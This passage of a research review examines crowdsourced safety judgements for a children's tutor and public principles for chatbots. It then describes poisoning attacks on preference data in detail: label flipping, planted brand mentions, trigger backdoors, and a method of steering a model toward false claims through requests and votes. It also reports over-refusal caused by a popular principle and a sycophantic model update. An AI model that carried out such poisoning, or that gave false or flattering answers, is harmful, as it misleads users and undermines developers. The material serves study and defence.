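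In the case-by-case task, a worker saw a child's diagram and a hint and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the hint applied. Each task contained one gold question whose right answer was "yes". These questions took no extra work to make, since every hint came with a diagram it was known to suit. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who said "no" to one. This check catches people who reject everything but not people who always answer "yes". In this baseline version, only 27% of the "yes" answers were right.

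More teaching didn't help. In one version, all but one of the questions in a worker's first task were tutorial questions with explanations, and precision was 25%. Mandel and colleagues suggest that workers may have mistaken the whole task for practice and made little effort, or that some workers can't be trained for this kind of judgement. Another version filled the first task with gold questions, including some whose right answer was "no". It produced only six "yes" answers from three workers, too few for a comparison.

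The researchers then tried "fake gold", a hint that cannot be right for any diagram. It is a message to the worker, such as encouragement to keep going because only a few questions remain. Anyone who says this message would help a child with the diagram on the screen is probably not reading. Fake gold catches people who always click "yes" without requiring an expert to find real cases where a hint would do harm. Precision rose to 61%.

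A second experiment kept fake gold and also asked workers for an explanation, but only when they answered "yes". They had to type at least eight words, at or above the reading level of a ten- or eleven-year-old, before continuing. Someone in a hurry could avoid the typing by answering "no", so carelessness now led to blocked hints instead of harmful ones. Precision was 87%, against 30% with fake gold alone. Two other additions, a "skip" button and keeping the same diagram throughout a task, also seemed to help, but less.

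| Experiment | Version of the task | "Safe" judgements | Workers who gave them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 37 | 5 | 27% |
| 1 | More tutorials | 28 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | Fake gold | 9 | 6 | 61% |
| 2 | Fake gold | 23 | 14 | 30% |
| 2 | Fake gold, explanation for "yes" | 15 | 9 | 87% |
| 3 | Fake gold, explanation for "yes" | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 3 | Fake gold, explanation for every answer | 37 | 17 | 45% |
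| 4 | Fake gold | 269 | 26 | 24% |
| 4 | Written rules | 1,246 | 7 | 41% |

The evidence for fake gold is weak. Its 61% score comes from only nine answers, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 85%. The same version of the task scored 30% and 24% in later experiments, about the same as the original baseline. The researchers didn't run the baseline again, so nobody knows whether fake gold still helped in those experiments.

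Requiring an explanation worked better, with 21 right answers out of 26 over two experiments. In the third experiment, 73% of answers were right when workers had to explain only a "yes", against 45% when they had to explain every answer. That difference could be chance. Workers also said "yes" 10.3% of the time under the first rule and 32.5% under the second, a difference that could not be chance.

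In roughly 110 judgements each, the workers who explained only a "yes" gave about 8 correct permissions and 3 wrong ones, while those who explained everything gave about 17 correct and 20 wrong. Requiring explanations only for "yes" thus removed most of the harmful hints, but also about half of the useful ones. This is probably a good trade for a children's tutor that blocks by default. Mandel and colleagues note that a designer who cares more about over-blocking could ask for explanations of "no" instead. A public tutor could likewise require people to explain a ban but let them lift one with a click, or the reverse, depending on which mistake does more damage.

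All of these percentages depend on the judgement of the first author, who decided whether each "yes" was right without seeing which version of the task it came from. The papers mention no second judge. The researchers didn't assess the "no" answers, so the experiments can't show what share of the good hints workers blocked.

### What one careless rule can do

The fourth experiment compared case-by-case judgements with written rules. The researchers spent about $109 on each. The rule-writers used the same kind of menus as the parent correcting the tutor, and their tasks took longer and paid more. The rule-writers' permissions were right 41% of the time, compared with 24% for case-by-case judgements.

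Rules were more precise than case-by-case judgements but led to more mistakes. Seven people wrote rules that produced 1,246 permissions, about 178 each, while 26 people judging single cases produced 269, about 10 each. At the measured error rates, the rules permitted about 735 harmful pairs of hints and diagrams, roughly 105 per person, and the single judgements permitted about 204, roughly 8 per person. A rule that says a hint suits "all states" permits about 540 pairs at once, while a careless label affects only one.

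The filter for rule-writers would not have caught that rule, because a rule that includes everything always includes the diagram for which an educator wrote the hint. The filter therefore guarded against over-blocking but missed rules that were too permissive, which are the more dangerous mistake in a system that blocks by default. A fake-gold hint would have caught such rules, because the only right rule for it is "no states", but the researchers didn't include one in the rule-writing task.

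The interface may also have led careful people into mistakes. Workers could combine eight properties of a diagram in any way, but many situations depended on other details, such as the exact position of a bar. The cautious answer was then "no states", which left the hint for case-by-case review. A worker who wanted to be helpful might instead have chosen the nearest rule the menus allowed, and permitted too much.

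The comparison between rules and cases is less certain than it looks. Workers chose which kind of task to take, so the rule-writers may have been more patient. The researchers checked 102 of the rules' permissions, but these came from at most 77 rules written by seven people. If one rule is wrong, many of its permissions are wrong too, so the sample provides much less independent evidence than 102 separate judgements would.

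Some of the workers may have been bots. During a pilot for this experiment, the quality of work fell sharply on every version of the task, while the press was reporting a wave of bots on Mechanical Turk. The researchers then required workers to have completed 1,000 tasks and to live in the United States, Canada or Singapore. Precision in the case-by-case task was still lower than before, and the researchers' best guess is that bots got past these requirements.

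Mandel and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the constraints were not quite ready for direct use, and suggested that experts confirm them first. They didn't test their proposal to combine people's work by majority vote, with unjudged pairs blocked by default. A vote needs several judgements on the same pair. At the experiment's rates of pay, one judgement on each of the 54,000 pairs would cost over $7,000, and five would cost about $36,000. A larger panel also can't correct a mistake that many people share, and the delayed trap in CarefulCar fooled about half of the players in one group.

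In an earlier project, crowd workers wrote the hints for an educational game. Mandel and colleagues say experts had to filter and revise the hints heavily before the game could use them. This is a reason for caution about having crowds prescribe rules in particular.

### Public statements as training principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for general principles instead of rules about particular cases. The AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had 1,002 US adults propose and vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but people could take part only if they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The team had received more spam in pilots without this filter.

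Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote on each other's short statements, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the team removed duplicates and anything hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion and scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. A statement scores about 0.77 if 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with it, but about 0.67 if the shares are 95% and 70%.

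The cut-off for the consensus score was 0.723. The team chose it to give the public list 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list, and not as a safety standard. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles. The cut-off excluded "AI should not give advice", which would have disabled much of the chatbot as a binding rule, and two opposite statements about whether individual liberty or the common good should come first.

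In Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers using principles from such a list, and the developer trains the chatbot on those comparisons. The team trained one model on the public list and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's list. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two performed about equally in mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness. Human raters rated the model trained on Anthropic's list slightly higher for harmlessness. The public model was more likely to affirm that the moon landings were real and to decline political questions.

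One of the public's principles was to prefer the response that is "least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, and the other model wrote one. The principle had broad support, since a statement needed the agreement of at least 72% of each opinion group to reach the cut-off. People probably had threats or frightening advice in mind and did not consider ghost stories. The team picked this prompt to bring out differences between the models, so it shows that a popular principle can cause over-blocking, but not how often.

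Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of how a model behaves under a principle before they vote. The Riddle Books interface already gave rule-writers such examples. For the tutor, following this suggestion would mean showing the parent several real lessons that a ban would change.

We can't learn from this project how an open system would cope with hostile submissions, because a recruitment company chose the participants, staff read every statement, and about three-quarters of the statements never reached the final scoring. Each remaining principle was also only one influence among 75. If a principle against scary content had been a hard ban instead, it would have blocked every scary story, regardless of the other 74 principles.

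### The public sets the goals and experts write the rules

Someone can want the right outcome and still be wrong about which rule will produce it. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the outcomes people want from the rules meant to produce them. In its example, a person judges chatbot replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, but without medical training she may favour a reply that makes matters worse. If she votes on replies or rules, her vote reflects her mistaken prediction as well as her goal, and she may seem to disagree with people who want the same outcome.

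In one experiment, about 600 members of the US public took part in two online discussions about how a chatbot should handle mental health questions. The first group produced a set of goals, such as helping a user avoid impulsive actions. Seven mental health experts improved the wording, and the second group voted. To be kept, a goal needed support from more than 75% of voters overall and more than 66% of every demographic group that the researchers tracked. The final sets had between 96% and 98% support. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, public support for a policy on chatbots and mental health was 76%.

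The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each of three types of question. One rule is never to tell users that a recommendation "will" improve their symptoms. Each rule has a weight, *w*, equal to the share of experts who expected it to help achieve a goal minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the goals. A language model grades how well a reply follows each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it. If *g* is that grade, the reply's total score is

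Σ *w* *g* / Σ *w*,

where the sums run over all the rules for that type of question.

This is called a rule-based reward, and a single rule has much less power in it than it would as a hard constraint. With 20 equally weighted rules, following one instead of breaking it changes the score by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores agreed closely with the experts' own ratings of 65 replies (a correlation of 0.84). The experiment shows that the rules measure what the experts wanted, but it doesn't show that they would improve a chatbot's behaviour, because Konya and colleagues didn't train one on the scores.

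Before considering how each rule would affect the goals, the experts had also said whether they personally supported it. On average, this first reaction had a correlation of −0.17 with how useful the rule turned out to be, compared with 0.23 for their considered assessment. With so few rules, both correlations could be due to chance, but they give little reason to trust quick approval of a proposed rule, even from a professional.

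A tutoring company could copy this arrangement by asking parents what hints should achieve and having teachers write the rules. Mandel and colleagues most wanted the public to notice harms in particular cases that no designer expected, and the company would lose that. Parents could still report bad hints to the teachers as evidence, but their reports would not take effect as rules.

### Automated and AI-assisted crowd work

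Mandel and colleagues worried about bots before chatbots could do this kind of work well. More recent measurements of chatbot use vary widely by recruitment site. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey in the summer of 2025 on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants. They looked for people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question, and they also asked directly about AI use. By these signs, 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk had used a chatbot.

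On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. These accounts may have belonged to a few people. Chatbots alone can't explain the gap between the platforms, because *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Wortman Vaughan, 2018) had already described a comparison in which Prolific's workers were less dishonest than Mechanical Turk's.

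The largest study finds little AI use on Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and the rate had not risen over time. The 1% figure could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all 408 workers used ChatGPT every week, or too low, because the study did not capture help from other chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues also cite an estimate that software agents completing studies with no human involved make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

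In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers with experience of collecting written answers had seen some that they believed a language model wrote. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have missed such answers.

Past approval does little to screen these workers out. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with an approval rate above 98%, much the same standard as in the Riddle Books experiments, and still found heavy chatbot use on Mechanical Turk. This is probably because researchers approve almost all submissions, so a high approval rate reveals little about a worker. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They also paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies known to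 forbid AI in their instructions.

Gold questions still catch some of this work. Current chatbots easily answered Xu and Malkin's reading-comprehension question, yet only 67% of the suspected chatbot users got it right, against 91% of the others. The suspected users probably pasted in chatbot text for the written questions and clicked through the multiple-choice ones themselves. A fully automated agent wouldn't make that mistake. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites tests in which AI agents passed ordinary attention checks as well as typical participants did. Fake gold would probably fail against such agents too, because any system that reads a message about how many questions remain can easily tell that it isn't a maths hint.

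The explanation requirement has probably lost more of its effectiveness. It deterred careless "yes" answers by making them tedious, but a chatbot can now write the required eight words in a second. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users wrote answers with a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for other people. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the signs of chatbot use, but 29% of the answers were then low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question.

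A chatbot might write a more accurate correction, such as a rule about fractions, than a hurried parent would, though none of these studies tested this. But AI help can also mean that a panel's members stop being independent. If five reviewers all ask the same chatbot whether a ban is sensible, the panel in effect has one reviewer. Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot answers were more alike than other people's answers.

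All of these studies measured paid work. Volunteers who correct a free tutor may be more careful because they aren't rushing to get paid, but they also don't have to meet any of the entry requirements. If their carelessness is as concentrated as AI use on Prolific, where 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, removing a few accounts would solve most of the problem, but only if the tutor could recognise those people when they came back.

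## Poisoning experiments on votes and preference ratings

A hostile voter can aim every vote at the same target, whereas honest mistakes are scattered across whatever people happen to look at. Since 2023, researchers have measured the effect of targeted votes by corrupting part of a model's preference data, training on it and comparing the result with a model trained on clean data. Early experiments gave the attacker extensive access, such as a copy of the whole dataset or the ability to write the answers that people compare. Later experiments restricted this access until the attacker could only type a prompt and vote on the reply, which is as much as a visitor could do with the imaginary tutor's thumbs buttons.

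### A dishonest annotator who flips rankings

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied a dishonest annotator hired by a developer to rank pairs of answers. The annotator can change which answer is recorded as better, but not the answers themselves. The aim is to make the chatbot's replies longer, because many companies charge by the length of the text. An annotator who profits from those charges would be the kind of strategic labeller that the theorems on strategyproofness describe.

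Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip. It starts with pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and keeps those that an unpoisoned reward model scores almost equally, so that flipping them does little damage to the chatbot's other behaviour. It then selects the pairs with the largest difference in length. The team flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of safety judgements, trained a reward model on the altered dataset, and used it to tune a 7-billion-parameter language model.

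The average reply grew from 63 tokens (words or parts of words) to 86. The poisoned model gave a longer reply than a cleanly trained one to 73.10% of test prompts. When the team instead picked the flips at random from the pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, the figure was 57.09%, not far above the 50% expected from chance differences between two models. The random flips also raised the share of harmful replies more, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the chosen flips. An attacker who selects votes carefully can therefore get more of the intended effect with fewer side effects that might give the attack away.

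The same method could change the chatbot's style. After the team flipped 5% of the labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in replies rose from 1.70% to 76.31%.

However, this attacker could read a dataset of about 330,000 pairs and choose the most useful 16,000 or so to flip. When the team flipped only 1% of the labels, the chosen flips were no longer clearly more effective than random ones. A visitor to the tutor can't see anyone else's votes and would struggle to cast 16,000.

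### Attackers who write the answers themselves

Developers often train on preference data that other people have published. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an attacker adds new pairs to such a dataset and writes some of the answers. One dataset came from Reddit, where readers' upvotes and downvotes determined which reply counted as better. The other contained 44,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. The team added 3,500 pairs to the Reddit data, a poison share of 1%, and 2,000 to the chatbot data, a share of 4.6%.

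For most of the poisoned pairs, a language model rewrote a good reply to mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. Each of these pairs ranked the rewritten reply above a poor one. Other pairs trained the reward model to penalise mentions with the slant the attacker did not want. A clean reward model scored the rewritten reply above the original good one 22% of the time on the chatbot data and 65% on the Reddit data. After poisoning, both figures were close to 90%, although the attacker had never supplied a pair comparing the rewritten reply with the original.

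Training then amplified the effect. For each prompt, the language model wrote 32 replies, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and the team trained the language model on the chosen replies. They repeated this cycle three times. If one reply in 20 mentions Coca-Cola, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is about 81%. A reward model that reliably favours such mentions can therefore make them typical within a single cycle.

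Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if mentions with the intended slant kept increasing and ended up in at least 10% of replies. Of their 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. On the chatbot data, favourable mentions of each of the six subjects ended up in at least 95% of replies, even when the subject had nothing to do with the question. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they stayed at about 3% of replies or less. A developer would almost certainly notice a chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, and the team note that an attacker might prefer to limit the mentions to certain prompts.

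This attacker also corrupted the example replies that the language model learned from before any rewards came in, which votes alone can't do. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably fail unless the language model already mentioned the subject in more than about 5.3% of its replies. The publisher who wants the tutor to advertise a workbook would face the same obstacle, because it has no advertisement to upvote if the tutor never mentions the workbook.

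*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. The attacker could alter prompts as well as answers, and used this to plant backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, in this case a short everyday sentence. One attack used 3% of the pairs to reward replies that mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The other used 5% of the pairs to reward the answer that was worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness.

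Some models picked up the planted mentions much more easily than others. Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger raised the mention rate by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably harder to poison. The increase was 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 78 in the largest, while the larger of two Yi-1.5 models was slightly harder to poison than the smaller. The effect also varied by subject within a single model. In Llama-3-8b, the increase was 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla.

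The attack on quality lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but truthfulness scores by only 2 to 20. Together with the results on length, exclamation marks and brand names, this suggests that corrupted preferences change how a model answers more readily than they change which claims it presents as true.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share between 0.01% and 5%. The logarithm of the mention frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the share. They concluded that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can alter behaviour substantially, but their own fitted equations suggest otherwise for small shares. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the equation gives these frequencies:

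| Share of poisoned pairs | Fitted frequency of Tesla in replies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |

Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, so the first tenth of a point has almost no effect.

Changing the training method helped only a little. In a separate test on Llama-2-7b, the attack on quality lowered scores by an average of 30 points under DPO and 23 under a related method called IPO. Another variant, rDPO, was designed to cope with wrong labels from careless labellers, but it gave almost no protection against a hostile one, and scores fell by 29 points.

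### A visitor who can only prompt and vote

Hillel and colleagues tested an attacker who can write prompts and vote on the model's answers but cannot write the answers. To get a false claim to upvote, the attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up if the model picks the false statement and a thumbs-down if it picks the true one.

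Models complied with this request fairly often. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model in the main experiments, did so 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. The team used GPT-5 only to check this step and didn't train it on the votes.

A reply that appears about half the time is the most useful one to reinforce. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model gives the false statement with probability *p* and the true one with probability 1 − *p*, and let *s* be the false statement's lead in score, which determines *p* through the Bradley–Terry formula. A thumbs-up on the false statement raises *s* in proportion to 1 − *p*, because there is little left to reinforce in a reply that the model almost always gives. A thumbs-down on the true statement raises *s* in proportion to *p*. The attacker gets to cast the thumbs-up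 with probability *p* and the thumbs-down with probability 1 − *p*, so the average push from one request is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is 0.5 when *p* is one half, but only about 0.02 when *p* is 1% or 99%. The attacker rarely has anything to reward if the model almost never makes the false claim, and further rewards change little if it almost always does. Each vote has about 25 times as much effect on a request where the model makes the false claim half the time as on a request at either extreme.

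*Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes a similar pattern in GRPO, a training method in which a model writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. Bad answers have the most influence when they make up about half of the group. By the paper's formula, they still have 80% of that influence when they make up a fifth of it.

Votes on an odd request can also change the model's replies to ordinary questions, because the same weights produce both kinds of reply and training cannot confine the change to the context in which the vote was cast. The attacker can strengthen the link by adding the ordinary question to the end of the odd request, so that the model learns to give the false claim when that question is present.

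To test this, Hillel and colleagues used KTO to train Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback from a public dataset. The false claim was that an invented animal exists. When asked to choose between this claim and a sensible statement, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the ordinary question to the requests.

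They tried the same attack with false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, and with computer code that skips a standard security check. To measure how much the attacker loses by not writing the training examples, they also inserted false answers to the ordinary question directly into the data.

| Target | Attacker's access and training method | Bad option chosen in a two-way test | Bad content in open-ended answers |
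|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Inserts answers directly, KTO | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and votes, KTO | 51–65%, from 5% | No clear effect |
| Financial news | Prompts and votes, KTO | 80.7%, from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes, KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and votes, DPO | 11% | 5% |

In these experiments, two hundred votes from someone with no special access changed which of two statements a model picked and made it write less secure code, so a voter can affect more than a chatbot's tone.

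### How much of the effect reaches ordinary answers

The large effects on factual claims appeared in a test that closely resembles the attack. In training, the model received a true and a false statement side by side and learned to pick the false one. The two-way test also required a choice between two statements. Some of the rise from 5% to 65% may therefore reflect a habit of picking that kind of false statement when both are shown, rather than a new belief about animals.

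The open-ended answers support this reading. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions about the animal or the financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even after training on as many as 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of answers contained the false content. By contrast, inserting the answers directly had produced the claim about the animal in 93% of open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned examples. An attacker who can only vote is much less able to get a false claim into open-ended answers, because the votes teach the claim in an artificial setting.

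Insecure code was the exception, at 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to overwrite what it knows with a new fact. Votes would therefore probably not teach the tutor to add fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, but they could much more plausibly make it favour full solutions, which it already knows how to write. Pupils who want their homework done could upvote a full solution whenever the tutor slips into giving one, without having to trick it into doing so.

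Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to deployed systems. Both models the team trained had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The untouched model already chose the false financial news 34% of the time, so it was not reliably right to begin with. The team also constructed the vote logs itself. Live products do learn from real votes, as the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 showed, but their developers may filter the votes in ways that outsiders can't test.

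The training method also made a large difference. The DPO result of 11% is much closer to the untouched model's 5% than to the KTO result of 51%, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO and KTO results comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a possible reason. DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and it can do so without making the preferred answer much more likely. In that paper's test, the attacker wanted the model to voice unprompted negative opinions of AI, and 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Two models learned to rank the attacker's answer higher in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other.

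But a developer can't rely on DPO for protection. The attacks in *PoisonBench* used it, and so did *DPOison-VL* (2026), which targeted models that process images as well as text. One of its attacks aimed to produce misleading answers about how healthy certain foods are. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded between 48.5% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, while accuracy on clean tests stayed above 95%. This attacker selected the most effective pairs from a larger pool of candidates, as RankPoison does. The contrast suggests that choosing effective pairs matters more than poisoning a large share of them, and a member of the public who sees only their own conversations has few pairs to choose from.

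### Does the number of bad votes matter, or their share?

A popular product would be safer than a small one if only the share of bad votes mattered, because an attacker would have to cast more votes to reach the same share. Popularity would give no protection if the number of bad votes mattered instead. Experiments that poison a growing share of a fixed dataset can't show which matters, since the number and the share rise together.

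Hillel and colleagues varied the number and proportion of poisoned examples separately, using the false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples, the effect was already statistically significant. When they mixed those 100 with 10,000 clean examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They concluded that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, and the clean ones don't cancel this because they concern other matters and push in unrelated directions.

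A patient person could cast 100 votes in an afternoon. If the model gives the false statement about half the time, they would need about 200 requests to get 100 chances to upvote it. However, the experiment measured only two-way choices, and its most diluted mixture was still about 1% poison. Meta's team trained its reward model for hearts on a million examples, and nobody has shown that 100 votes would still have an effect when diluted that much.

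The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters concerns other stages of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

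Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The trigger in these runs stopped the model from refusing requests, and other researchers have planted backdoors of that kind through preference data. But the attacker in Souly and colleagues' experiments supplied whole documents or answers, which gives much more control than a vote. Anthropic, which took part in the research, claims the pretraining result only for simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

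Two papers from 2026 studied other effects of poisoned pretraining data, so they neither replicate this result nor refute it. They do show that the answer depends on what the attacker wants. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text when a share ε of its training text is corrupted. The relative loss of quality was roughly

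Δ = *C* ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how far its training has progressed. For general damage of this sort, the share does matter.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested bias without any trigger. They added text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poisoned text made up a fixed share of the data, at most 0.1%, so the largest model saw about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The bias after pretraining was about the same, which suggests that the number of poisoned tokens alone does not determine it.

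These findings are consistent if clean data weakens an attack only when it contradicts the poison. Ordinary text never includes the attacker's trigger, and a general feedback dataset presumably contains nothing about an invented animal. Adding more of either doesn't counteract the attack, so its success depends on the number of poisoned examples. But ordinary text does discuss Boeing and Airbus, so a larger collection contains more text that counteracts the poison. Votes should work the same way, which would agree with Wojtowicz and colleagues' theorem that a person's influence on a question is their share of the votes on it.

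Suppose an attacker casts 100 hostile votes on one of the tutor's hints, out of a million votes in the whole dataset. The attacker holds 89% of the votes on that hint if honest users have cast 12, but only 2% if they have cast 5,000. The attacker's share of the whole dataset is one in 10,000 in both cases. Hillel and colleagues didn't test the second case, in which many honest users vote the other way on the same question, though a developer of a busy product would want that experiment most.

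The public can also reach feedback data more easily than pretraining data. Graf and colleagues estimate that text posted in comments has about a 0.13% chance per web page of ending up in a typical training collection. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. With a feedback button, the developer collects the attacker's votes directly, and an attacker may need only hundreds of them. But developers know where the votes came from, can inspect them before training, and can limit how much any one account contributes, as covered in the tests of filtering by track record.

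### Finding and removing poisoned votes

Ordinary quality checks would miss most of these attacks. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the model's score on a general-knowledge test stayed at about 60% after it learned the false claim about the animal. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned reward models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary pairs, at about 72%. The models in *PoisonBench* mostly behaved normally until the trigger appeared. To detect such an attack, a developer has to test for the particular behaviour the attacker wanted, which usually means guessing it in advance.

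Screening the data before training is difficult because a false preference can look like an unusual taste. Wang and colleagues tried removing the 5% of examples that the reward model fit worst. The share of prompts with longer replies fell only from 73% to 65%, and harmful replies rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. This is unsurprising because RankPoison picks pairs that look like close calls. The filter probably removed many honest judgements about difficult cases along with some of the poisoned examples.

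Filters also did poorly against poisoned fine-tuning examples in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). Without a filter, the attack succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with a rate close to zero on clean data. Two word-frequency filters and two that used a language model as a judge lowered the success rate only to between 48% and 53%. The poisoned data were written examples, not votes, but a vote gives a filter even less text to examine.

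The attack by Hillel and colleagues may be easier to spot, because it relies on requests that few honest users would make. A developer could exclude votes on conversations in which the user asked for a random choice or dictated the possible replies. But an attacker could look for other ways to make a model vary its replies, and sometimes no trick is needed. For example, this filter would not exclude the votes of a pupil who upvotes full solutions in ordinary conversations.

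Baumgärtner and colleagues found a more promising defence: keeping the reward model's training data separate from the language model's. They took language models that had already learned from poisoned data and used a clean reward model to choose among their replies. It picked few of the planted mentions, except where most of the replies contained one. The team simulated this selection but didn't train a language model on the chosen replies. For the tutor, the company would train the reward model on judgements from a trusted group of teachers. It could then use public votes to find hints that need attention, or check whether a model trained on those votes scores worse with the teachers' reward model.

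It is unclear whether further honest training would remove what a model has learned from poisoned votes. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They drew no firm conclusion about why. Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction tuning left about 40% of the planted bias in their smallest model but less than 15% in the larger ones. Both results concern pretraining. Hillel and colleagues stopped once the model had learned the false claim, so their work doesn't show how long the claim would last under further honest feedback.

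The dependable remedy is still to retrain without the suspect votes, which can take little computing time. Hillel and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on a single high-end chip, and they changed the model through a small set of added weights, which a developer can store separately and detach. A developer who saves each round of updates in this way could undo a whole round within minutes. To remove only the bad votes, the developer needs a record of who cast each vote and a way to tell which ones were hostile. Otherwise, the developer has to discard the honest votes from that round too.

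## Poisoning experiments on rules, patches and shared memories

No published experiment appears to have measured how much harm hostile strangers could do by submitting hard rules to an AI system. Nor does any appear to have attacked the same system through both rules and ratings, which would be the fairest way to compare them. The closest evidence comes from experiments on systems that store corrections outside the model, or that train a safety filter on user reports. In most of these experiments, either the corrections were honest or the attacker used a route other than a public form.

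### Fixes that work without retraining

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) built something close to the tutor's rules in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*. A patch is a sentence of the form "if *c*, then *q*", such as "if food is described as bomb, then food is good". Their main test model classified reviews as positive or negative, and sometimes misread slang such as "the tacos were the bomb".

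They added two parts to the model. The gate reads a review *x* and estimates the probability *g*(*x*,*c*) that the patch's condition holds. The interpreter works out the answer *I*(*x*,*q*) that would follow if it does. If *f*(*x*) is the original model's answer, the patched answer is

*g*(*x*,*c*) *I*(*x*,*q*) + [1 − *g*(*x*,*c*)] *f*(*x*).

When the gate value is 0.9, the patch supplies 90% of the final answer and the original model supplies 10%. Some patches are prescribing rules, which skip the interpreter and set the answer directly. If the library holds several patches, only the one with the highest gate value takes effect.

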